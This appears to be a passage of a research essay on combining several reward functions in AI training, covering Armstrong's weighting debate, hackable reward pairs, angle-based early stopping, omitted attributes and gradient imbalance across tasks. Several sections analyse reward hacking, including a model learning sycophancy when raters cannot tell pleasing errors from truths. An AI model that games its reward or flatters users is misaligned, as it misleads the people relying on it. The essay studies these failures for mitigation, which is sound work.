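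Armstrong originally called the harmful case "negative-sum", but corrected the essay after a commenter objected that its rewards add up to 1.4, more than the compromise's 1.2. The corrected version ties the danger to the shape of the Pareto frontier, and the commenter then explained how that shape relates to the robot's beliefs. Where the frontier bulges outwards, the robot needs strong beliefs before it goes to an extreme. Where it is flat or curves inwards, moderate beliefs are enough, and a small change in them can send the robot to the opposite extreme.

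How often real rewards resemble the harmful square is debatable. Flo, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, expected limited resources to make rewards conflict. Armstrong replied that most of the economy involves limited resources and still produces mutual gains, and that the worse conflicts are between opposed goals. One example is the conflict between creating as many flourishing lives as possible and negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering first.

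Armstrong and the commenter also discussed normalisation, which keeps a 1% chance of a reward multiplied by 100 from counting as much as certainty about the original reward. Armstrong saw this as separate from the frontier's shape, but the commenter showed how the two are connected. If each reward is first put on a scale from 0 to 1, any later difference in scale acts like a change in the robot's beliefs, just as counting zinc in sacks acted like a change in the mine owner's weights. Armstrong liked this view, which also shows that a small change in scale can reverse the original verdict. If the right square gives 1.01 per turn instead of 1, it is worth about 0.504, and the robot goes right forever.

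*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay from earlier in 2019, had already challenged the idea that averaging over guesses protects the true reward. A guess's weight sets the rate at which the robot trades one reward for another, but doesn't reserve a share of resources. In the essay's example, an AI gives 50% weight each to maximising paperclips and maximising staples. It won't turn half the universe into each, but it might make an object that serves as both. If such an object takes much more material, the AI will gamble on one product and ignore the other guess.

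The essay adds that a true reward with a weight of half or less is not guaranteed to be served at all. A short calculation shows why. If every reward runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w, a policy that serves the true reward fully scores at least w, and a policy that serves it only to level x scores at most wx + (1 − w). The second policy can score as high as the first only if x is at least (2w − 1)/w. The best policy therefore gives the true reward at least a third of its maximum at w = 0.6 and about 0.4% at w = 0.501, but nothing is guaranteed at 0.5 or below.

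Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If that reward falls steeply once something essential is missing, maximising the weighted sum will avoid most of the loss. The essay's author preferred to rely on the tendency of plausible guesses to agree, since they come from the same evidence, but conceded that this wasn't quite enough, because a highly optimised plan is likely to be unusual and the guesses share less evidence about unusual plans.

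### When the robot can learn more

Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's essay, pointed out that the essay assumes the robot can't learn more about the true reward. Armstrong agreed with him that if the robot can learn more, committing to the most likely reward or to the weighted average is almost always worse.

Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short proof of the general principle. An agent that acts at once must pick one action for all the possibilities, so the most it can expect is the maximum of the averages. If it first learns which possibility is real, it can pick the best action for each and expect the average of the maxima, which is never smaller. The proof assumes that learning is free, that it doesn't change what any action is worth in each possibility, and that the agent will respond rationally to what it learns.

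If the robot could ask which square gives the reward, its expected reward would rise from 0.501 to 1 per turn from then on, so it should be willing to use almost half its turns to find out. Even an informant who was right only 80% of the time would raise its expected reward to 0.8 per turn. A developer who can still ask users what they want is in the same position, and has little excuse for relying on a 50.1% guess.

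But an AI may stop learning while it is still uncertain. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that an AI shouldn't put unlimited effort into investigating ever finer details of human preferences, and that the available evidence may not be able to distinguish between some of its guesses about them. The AI would then optimise the average of the remaining guesses, and the earlier objections would apply to those guesses.

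### From rival guesses to people

If the right-hand guess is false, nobody loses anything when the robot ignores it. Suppose instead that the two rewards belong to the farmers and the shore residents who share a dam, and that a government weights them 0.501 and 0.499. The arithmetic is the same, but the residents exist whatever their weight, so they lose something if the policy ignores their reward.

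They also have no reason to give the consent that Armstrong's argument relies on. They know where they live, and if they also know the weights, agreeing to serve only the community with the larger weight means accepting a certain 0 instead of 0.495. Their consent would be plausible if both communities had accepted the rule before anyone knew which would get the larger weight.

Philosophers imagine people in this position using the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts two accounts of how they would choose. John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so pick whatever gives the highest average utility. John Rawls thought they should use maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome.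 On the robot's board, with one person on each side, Harsanyi's rule selects the harmful square, worth 0.7 on average, while maximin selects the compromise, where the worse-off person gets 0.5. So ignorance of their place doesn't by itself determine whether people would agree to leave someone unserved.

Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being any person, not an equal chance of being in either group. With 900 farmers and 100 residents, the chooser has a 90% chance of being a farmer. Staying left is then worth 0.9 and the compromise 0.68, so the chooser would abandon the residents because there are few of them. In Armstrong's argument, each reward had an even chance of being the favourite. A small group's reward doesn't, and the group's members usually know this. For example, someone who speaks a minority language can guess, before any developer asks, that a chatbot's training will give their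 language a small weight.

Rawls reserved maximin for special cases of choice under uncertainty, and Armstrong later argued against taking a minimum over possible rewards. Rawls thought maximin suitable when there is little basis for estimating probabilities, when the guaranteed minimum is good enough that people care relatively little about getting more, and when the alternatives include outcomes they could not accept. He later said the last two conditions matter most. Those two may well hold when residents' homes would flood, but they are unlikely to hold when users dislike how a chatbot formats its tables.

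Lara Buchak defends a position between these two, a rule that gives the worst-off extra weight without making them the only concern. Weithman notes in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) that Buchak's defence also depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Rawls uses the agreement to work out what people's existing convictions about justice imply, not to create new obligations. Even on that reading, Rawls requires more than Armstrong's ex ante test does, because the parties must choose principles they could still willingly support after learning their actual position. Parties who turned out to be residents would find it very hard to support a rule that leaves them with nothing forever so that the farmers can have slightly more than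 both groups combined would get from an even division.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (Mahtani, 2020) describes a further difficulty with the ex ante test. A doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose is worth 4, and no dose is worth 0. The doctor knows that one patient has already arrived but not which one. Giving the whole dose to the first arrival is worth an expected 5 each to Alice and Belinda, so both seem to do better than if the doctor splits it. But the patients can also be described as "the first to arrive" and "the second to arrive", and under those descriptions they get 10 and 0, so the second to arrive would prefer the 4 from a split dose.

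Armstrong's rule has the same ambiguity. Before anyone knows the probabilities, the left-hand and right-hand rewards each have an even chance of being fully served, but if the rewards are described as the likelier and the less likely, the likelier one gets everything and the other gets nothing. Mahtani shows that if one favourable description were enough, the test would nearly always approve whichever policy has the higher total expected welfare, so asking whether each person would consent would add almost nothing to comparing the totals. Mahtani prefers to require that a policy be better for everyone under every way of describing them. By that standard, the residents can't be presumed to consent, because one description picks them out as the group with the smaller weight, and shuttling is better for that group.

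## The combined score as a proxy for what is wanted

In the dam example, everyone knew what the farmers and the residents wanted, and the dispute was about who should go without. Developers often have a more basic problem because the sum they maximise isn't quite what they want. Two different reward functions almost always conflict somewhere, so an imperfect sum will nearly always favour some policy its designers would reject. How much harm this does depends on which policies training reaches and on what the sum leaves out.

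### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of this kind of conflict. Two reward functions are a hackable pair if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if moving from some available policy π to another, π′, raises the return under the first and lowers it under the second. If no two available policies do this, the pair is unhackable. The definition is symmetric, so either reward function can be the proxy.

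Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. If the two functions rank all policies in the same order, they are equivalent and never conflict. If every policy earns the same return from one of the functions, that function is trivial, and no change of policy can lower its return.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. The two reward functions never conflict, because neglecting the kitchen can at most cancel out the gain from one rewarded room. If the reward counts only the attic, they do conflict, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

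The harmless version becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, even though neither reward function has changed. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing. Its expected reward is 0.5, and its expected value to the owner is also 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1 to the owner, so switching from that policy to the random one raises the reward while leaving the owner worse off.

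### Why almost every pair is hackable

Suppose the available policies include at least one policy and every sufficiently small variation on it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial reward functions are then unhackable only if they are equivalent.

The reason is that expected returns are linear in visit counts. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action and adding up the results gives the expected return:

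$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, an answer's visit count is the probability that the prompt comes up and the chatbot gives that answer.

If we treat the visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point. The points that tie with π on the first reward form a flat sheet through π, as do those that tie with it on the second. If the two sheets differ, they cross at π and divide the space around it into four wedges. In two of these wedges, one reward is higher than at π and the other is lower. Every small variation on π is available, so some available policy lies in one of those two wedges, and the pair is hackable.

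The two rewards can avoid this only if their sheets coincide and both rewards increase towards the same side. Linearity then extends the agreement to all other policies, because the sheets for any one reward are parallel.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by ignoring bad policies, which a competent algorithm would never produce, or very random ones. The theorem still applies to the policies within any fixed margin of the best return, because they include at least one policy together with all its small variations. The same is true of the policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

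The theorem doesn't strictly cover neural networks, because a network can't represent every small variation on a policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a different proof that suggests what happens in a network. The proof shows that some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other unless the gradients, the directions in which the two returns rise fastest, point the same way. The same reasoning works for a network's parameters, so two rewards avoid conflict only if their gradients point the same way throughout training.

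The result is different when only finitely many policies are available, such as the robot's eight non-random choices of which rooms to clean. In their original theorem, Skalse and colleagues stated that every reward function then has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies have different visit counts. To find the partner, one gradually turns the reward function into its opposite. Before any two policies swap places in the ranking, they must tie. At the first tie, the altered reward function gives equal scores to policies that the original ranked differently, but it hasn't yet reversed the order of any pair.

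*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this result. If there are only two policies, the first tie makes them equal, so the altered reward function is trivial. Any other reward function either ranks the two policies the same way or reverses them. The same problem arises whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, and the corrected theorem excludes that case. The correction matters little in practice, because the visit counts of realistic sets of policies almost never lie on a line. The theorem also shows only that some suitable partner exists, which doesn't help developers who are using a different reward function.

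### Trade-offs and Goodhart failures

A weighted sum of reward functions is itself a reward function, so the main theorem applies to the sum and any one of its components. With a rich set of policies, the two are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is trivial. They can rank policies alike if the rest of the sum is a fixed linear function of that component, as when one component is time saved in minutes and another is time saved in seconds. Correctness and brevity are not related this way, since one policy can be briefer than another and equally correct. A weighted sum of correctness and brevity will therefore sometimes favour a less correct policy over a more correct one.

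There is nothing inherently wrong with a combined score that rises while one of its components falls. When the mine owner weighted the metals equally and moved the equipment from the copper pit to the mixed site, which yields 6 tonnes of each metal, copper fell from 10 tonnes to 6 and the weighted sum rose from 5 to 6. The sum and the copper yield are a hackable pair, but the owner has made an ordinary trade-off. A sum that could never rise while copper fell would be useless for weighing copper against zinc.

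A Goodhart failure requires a conflict between the aggregate and the true objective. Policies A and B, which scored (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.95, 0.95, 0.05), show how the verdict depends on what the developers want:

| True objective | Policy A | Policy B | Is the move to B a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.65 | No |
| Average with half the weight on the third task | 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes |
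| Score on the worst task | 0.60 | 0.05 | Yes |

The third task's low score is still a reason for developers to check what they want, ideally by having people judge the model's behaviour as a whole instead of relying on the same sum again. High component scores don't rule out a failure either, because all of them can rise while the true objective falls if the sum omits something important.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the policies available to training, limit how hard they optimise, or use methods that don't simply maximise a reward, such as training under constraints. They also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is met whenever a harmful change exists, even if training never finds it. The size of the harm doesn't matter either, so a loss of 0.001 counts the same as a catastrophe.

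The definition's symmetry makes it even stricter. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple policies with high true reward and low proxy reward. Training may produce these policies early on, which encourages developers to trust the proxy, and then move away from them as the proxy reward rises further.

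Nearly all proxies are hackable, so the label "hackable" can't be used to separate good proxies from bad ones. Doing so requires a measure of how much two rewards differ.

### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues compare the two reward functions by the angle between them, treating each as an arrow in the space of visit counts. They first remove any part of a reward that affects all policies equally, such as a bonus for every answer. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and at 180° the rankings are reversed. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that any angle above zero makes the pair hackable on a rich set of policies, but a small angle leaves less room for serious conflict.

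The angle also helps to explain why the true objective often rises before it falls. Suppose a chatbot can answer one prompt in three ways, and starts by choosing each a third of the time:

| Answer | Aggregate reward | True value | Probability at start | Probability once nonsense is gone | Probability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Showy | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1 |
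| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The angle between the aggregate reward and the true value is about 41°. Steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the aggregate fastest, first moves probability from nonsense to the other two answers, giving the showy one twice as much as the sound one. This raises the average aggregate reward from 0.6 to 0.91 and the average true value from 0.5 to 0.72. Once nonsense reaches zero probability, the only way to raise the aggregate further is to replace sound answers with showy ones, which brings the aggregate to 1 and the true value back down to 0.5.

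The possible policies here form a triangle, and training changed direction when it hit an edge. In larger problems, they form a polytope with many faces. If the angle is below 90° and training starts in the interior, the true objective always rises at first. Each time training reaches a new face, it has to turn, and the true objective may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that steepest ascent gains less and less proxy reward per unit of distance. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly similar paths.

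Developers can use the slowdown as a warning even if they don't know the true objective. Suppose they know only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when the proxy's rate of gain drops below sin θ times its initial rate. If developers stop training at that point, they avoid any later fall in the true reward.

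In the chatbot example, sin θ is about 0.65. Once nonsense is gone, the aggregate rises at only about 0.19 of its initial rate, which is below 0.65, so the rule stops training at a true value of 0.72, just before the decline. But the rule would also stop training at this point if the aggregate were exactly right, because the developers knew only that the angle was *at most* 41°. Stopping would then give up the improvement from 0.91 to 1.

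Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in 2023 on the same simulated worlds in which they had looked for Goodhart's law. It prevented the fall in the true reward every time, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the world, and was smaller when the angle was small. They recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a Goodhart failure is essential. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit for the angle, and the protection can fail completely if the true angle is larger. Nobody can write down the arrow for "a good answer" and measure the angle directly, but developers could estimate it by having experts judge some of the behaviour.

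The geometry also limits the harm wrong weights can do. If the true objective is a weighted sum of the same components as the aggregate, both arrows lie between the components' arrows. As long as no two components are more than 90° apart, the angle between the aggregate and the true objective can't exceed the largest angle between two components. So if the components nearly agree, badly chosen weights do little harm. This limit doesn't apply when the true objective includes something that the aggregate omits.

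### What happens to omitted qualities

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models omissions as a problem of limited resources. People value several attributes of the world, but a constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

In the paper's main example, a website recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

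Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total value of 16. As the robot shifts attention towards the two measured attributes, the total rises at first, because the site had neglected them. The highest possible total is 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise beyond that point. If no attribute can fall below zero, the robot ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while the total value has fallen to 14.1, below the initial 16.

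Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little further to raise a measured one. The proxy's weights don't change this, because they affect only how the robot divides resources among the measured attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may be optimal, because sometimes the best use of a resource is to put all of it elsewhere. The damage in the example is also limited, because well-being can't fall below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can fall very far.

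Their second theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily large losses. For any level of value, the possible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. In other words, it must be impossible to keep value above a fixed level while raising one attribute without limit at the expense of another. The website meets this condition because each further unit of revenue requires giving up more of everything else. The condition fails if two attributes can add up to at most 10 and people care only about their sum. Shifting resources from one attribute to the other then does no harm, however far it goes, so a proxy can omit one of them without any loss.

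The condition is an assumption about the world, though a plausible one for many things people care about. The result also depends on the robot optimising the proxy all the way. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* called the paper interesting and novel but recorded a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that designers can do better if they revise the proxy as conditions change. On the website, designers would notice that diversity had fallen to 5 and add it to the proxy before it fell further.

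### Teachers, piece rates and fixed wages

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, because both must state what they want in terms that someone or something else can follow, and those terms always leave something out.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic theory of jobs with several tasks. One of its examples is the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure. Paying factory workers by the piece has the same problem if the quality of their output is hard to judge, or if they neglect the machines to produce more.

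In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the employer sees only noisy signals of the results. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus based on each signal. Economists had mostly studied a single task, where a larger bonus makes people work harder but exposes them to more risk. With several tasks, a bonus also changes how people divide their effort. If the burden of work depends only on total effort, an hour on an unmeasured task is as burdensome as an hour on a measured one but earns no bonus.

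A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, even when the employer can measure one task well. It removes the worker's reason to neglect the other tasks, provided the worker will make some effort without a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed salary.

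Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should also put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and give strong incentives only in the first job. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-level thinking, paying the first teacher based on test scores would not harm the teaching of higher-level thinking.

The comparison with AI has limits. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a worker comes to a job with their own interests, whereas an AI system has no values until someone gives it an objective. A teacher neglects creative writing because teaching it takes up the teacher's own time. A model in training has no such reason to neglect a task, so any neglect must come from the objective, the training process or the limits of what the model can do.

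That contrast is overstated for language models. A model learns from human text before reinforcement learning starts, and it may write clearly or admit uncertainty without any reward for doing so. In this respect it resembles a teacher who would encourage curiosity on a fixed salary. But a constant reward wouldn't work like that salary, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. The closest equivalent is to train less on the measured qualities, or to penalise drift from the original model more heavily, so that the model keeps more of its unrewarded habits.

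### Is neglect inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask theory to AI and reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, and they describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers can fix.

In their model, the agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities. More effort improves a quality, with diminishing returns. People value quality i at weight wᵢ, but the agent acts as if it were maximising a sum with different weights, the effective weights:

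$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives to quality i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than what people want, drives the agent's behaviour. An unmeasured quality keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight.

For example, suppose there are three qualities with true weights (1, 1, 1), and the evaluation measures only the first two, each with weight 1. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are (1, 1, 0.5). Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the total effort be 1. People get the most value when each quality receives one third of the effort, which gives a total value of 3 × √(1/3), or about 1.732.

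The agent instead divides its effort so that a little more would bring the same effective benefit on any quality. With square-root returns, effort is then proportional to the square of the effective weight. The squares are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the shares of effort are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. These give qualities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and a total value of 1.667.

Effort on the unmeasured quality has fallen by two thirds, but the total value has fallen by less than 4%. Part of the reason is that the other two qualities have improved. The unmeasured quality itself has fallen from 0.577 to 0.333, a loss of 42%. Lower effective weights make things worse, and how much worse depends on whether good performance on one quality can make up for poor performance on another:

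| Effective weight of third quality | Its share of effort | Total value if qualities add | Total value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 1.732 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 1.667 | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.481 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.414 | 0 |

Ignoring the third quality completely reduces the value by about 18% if the qualities add, but reduces it to zero if they multiply, as they roughly would if the third were whether a medicine is safe to take. Under-investment is therefore a much weaker result than collapse, and becomes collapse only if training nearly eliminates effort on a quality that nothing else can replace.

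The claim of inevitability also depends heavily on the formula for the effective weights, which assumes that agents give less weight to unmeasured qualities. Wang and Huang's proof that under-investment follows from this assumption is sound. But the assumption is about behaviour and is separate from their axioms, which don't imply under-investment on their own. Those axioms, which they say no alignment researcher should find deniable, are that quality has several dimensions, evaluation is limited, agents respond to evaluation and resources are finite.

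Wang and Huang define limited evaluation as producing fewer numbers than there are qualities. An evaluation that reports only the sum of the three qualities is therefore limited, yet an agent that maximises this sum divides its effort exactly as people want. Wang and Huang object that a single score lets the agent optimise in only one direction, but that does no harm if the direction is right. Producing such a score is hard because it requires judging all three qualities accurately, not because the evaluation outputs too few numbers.

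The proposed test for over-investment also needs a correction. It divides each quality's effective weight by its true weight and predicts, for measured qualities, too much effort if the ratio is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the example, the ratio for each measured quality is exactly 1, yet effort on each rises from 33% to 44%. If the evaluation gave them weights of 0.9 instead, their ratio would be 0.95, and each would still get about 44% of the effort. Doubling all the effective weights would double every ratio without changing the agent's behaviour. Only the ratios' relative sizes matter, so a developer should compare them across qualities instead of checking each against 1.

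With that change, the method could still help find qualities that an evaluation measures badly. Wang and Huang's example is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. If human raters can't reliably distinguish an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, a reward model trained on their choices will give too much weight to pleasing people and too little to accuracy. The model then learns to flatter, even though both qualities affect the score. The main difficulty is still estimating the true weights.

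Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, while the budget for evaluation probably grows more slowly. Under their assumptions, the share of qualities that developers evaluate approaches zero. However, many of those interactions may hardly matter. Good work on evaluated qualities may also improve unevaluated ones, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that such correlation weakens the effect. They suggest giving one model increasingly large sets of tools and checking whether the unevaluated qualities get worse, which would be a better guide than the number of pairs.

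Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue on broader grounds that Goodhart failure is inevitable. Their reasons are that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent for any formula to capture fully, and that training never finds the formula's exact optimum. They also draw on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the effects of selecting only the policies with the highest proxy scores.

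According to these results, the outcome depends mostly on whether extreme values are more common in the true objective or in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the true objective, the highest scores mostly belong to excellent policies, and optimisation stays useful. If they are more common in the error, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and the proxy may stop being informative or harder optimisation may make things worse, in some cases without limit.

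Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They make a convincing case that there will be some error, but a weaker one that the harmful case is the default, because the mathematical results cover particular families of distributions and they say that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a given system. That uncertainty doesn't establish that things will get worse, but it is a good reason to stop periodically and measure what the aggregate leaves out.

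## Tasks that share one network

Policy B's third task can still end up with a score of 0.05 even if the developers maximise an aggregate that matches exactly what they want and every prompt makes clear which task it belongs to. Clear prompts rule out missing information, one of the three sources of conflict described earlier, but the tasks still share a network. A network stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most parameters affect every task. An update that improves algebra therefore also changes how the model translates. If translation gets worse as a result, researchers call this negative transfer.

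### How a step can raise the total and harm a task

A task's gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises its expected return fastest, and its length shows how fast. Take a network with two parameters, where task 1 has the gradient (10, 0) and task 2 has (−1, 1). Training on the plain sum follows (9, 1). After a small step of size η in that direction, each return changes by about η times the inner product of the task's gradient with the step:

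$$\Delta J_1\approx\eta\,(10,0)\cdot(9,1)=90\eta,\qquad \Delta J_2\approx\eta\,(-1,1)\cdot(9,1)=-8\eta$$

The total rises by 82η while task 2 gets worse. The gradients conflict, meaning their inner product is negative (here −10). But task 2 gets worse only because task 1's gradient is so long. If that gradient were (1, 0), the sum would be (0, 1), and a step along it would improve task 2 and leave task 1 unchanged.

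The decline in task 2 is avoidable. A step along (1, 2) would improve both tasks, and so would optimizing a weighted sum that gives task 2 between 5 and 10 times the weight of task 1. A decline in task 2 therefore doesn't show that the tasks are incompatible.

The calculation is reliable only for small steps, because gradients change as the parameters move. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) studied language models that learn several domains together and found that gradients pointed in compatible directions in nine of 16 replicates. Performance on a task still fell substantially in some of those nine, so checking for conflicting gradients can miss harm.

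### Large rewards and frequent tasks

In the older policy-gradient methods, multiplying a task's rewards by ten makes its gradient ten times as large. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* when they trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. The running average of returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling.

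Hessel and colleagues' method, PopArt, tracks the mean and standard deviation of returns in each game and computes updates from the normalised returns. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's final return-prediction layer so that the predictions stay the same. The researchers scored each game on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. With the games' original rewards, the agent's median score was 0.3% without PopArt and 107.0% with it.

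Researchers had usually dealt with differences in reward scale by clipping every reward to a small range, which teaches an agent to seek frequent rewards instead of large ones. With clipping, the median score was 59.7% without PopArt and 110.7% with it. PopArt also gives each game its own return prediction, which adds some capacity. To check for this effect, the researchers trained a control agent with separate predictions but no normalisation, and it did slightly worse than the original agent without PopArt.

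Some of the failure without PopArt came from summing raw scores, which gives most of the weight to games with high scores. PopArt's normalisation changed these implicit weights, and one network could then play most of the games reasonably well.

GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, but gradients from different tasks can still differ greatly in length. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO and sampled every task equally often. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for a set of maths problems. In a second mixture of tasks, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for harder maths, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long.

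Tasks with long gradients didn't consistently improve more, so their improvement doesn't justify this imbalance. Programming was among the tasks that improved least, and arithmetic hardly improved after the early part of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points. They could not explain the differences in gradient length by reward, advantage or the length of prompts and answers. They didn't test a method that evens out the gradients, so the experiment doesn't show how much the imbalance lowers accuracy.

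A task can also dominate because it appears more often in the training prompts. A task's share of the prompts acts as its weight, so pooling datasets lets their sizes set the weights. One English–French translation dataset has 40.9 million examples and an English–Romanian one has 610,000, so pooling them would give Romanian a weight of about 1.5%. *Chem-R* (2025), which describes a model for chemistry, warns that simple mixing favours tasks that are easy or have a lot of data. The model's developers measured accuracy on each task before the final stage of training and then sampled the weaker tasks more often.

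### Early success and total failure

Even with equal rewards and equal sampling, a task that gets ahead early can hold back the others. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, demonstrate this in a problem with two situations and two actions, where each situation rewards a different action. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a shared one that favours the same action in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation. If a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂), training changes them at the rates

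$$\dot J_1=2a^2-ab,\qquad \dot J_2=2b^2-ab$$

With J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₂ falls at about 0.006. The agent learns from its own attempts, and in the second situation it rarely tries the right action, so it gets few rewards to learn from. Learning in the first situation also moves the shared parameter in the wrong direction for the second. When J₁ gets close to 1, this interference fades and J₂ starts to recover. But at J₂ = 0.1, J₂ rises at only 0.016, less than a sixth of J₁'s earlier rate.

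Both probabilities eventually approach 1, so the situations don't really conflict. But a developer who stopped training on the plateau would see one task solved and another neglected. In simulations that started from poor performance, learning slowed to a rate of 0.00001 or less in 20% of runs. With eight situations instead of two, runs went through more plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when each situation had its own network, and also with supervised learning, which shows the network the right action whether or not it would have tried it.

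This problem is worse in GRPO, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt when its answers all fail or all succeed, and on hard tasks they often all fail. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at one task and 50% at another. With eight answers per prompt, all eight fail on about 92% of the hard task's prompts (0.99⁸), while fewer than 1% of the other task's prompts get answers that are all right or all wrong. If the developers sample both tasks equally, the hard task supplies only about 7% of the prompts that the model learns from. Sampling 64 answers per prompt would help, but all 64 would still fail on about 53% of the hard task's prompts.

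DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uninformative prompts and samples new ones. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this tilts each batch further towards tasks with fewer uninformative prompts, even if the developers gave a weak task more weight. They keep sampling until every task has its intended share of informative prompts or a fixed budget runs out. They also estimate how many prompts each task will lose and sample extra in advance. For the 1% task, that would mean about 13 times as many prompts, unless the cap on oversampling is lower. Extra sampling can't help a task on which the model never succeeds, because none of its prompts are informative.

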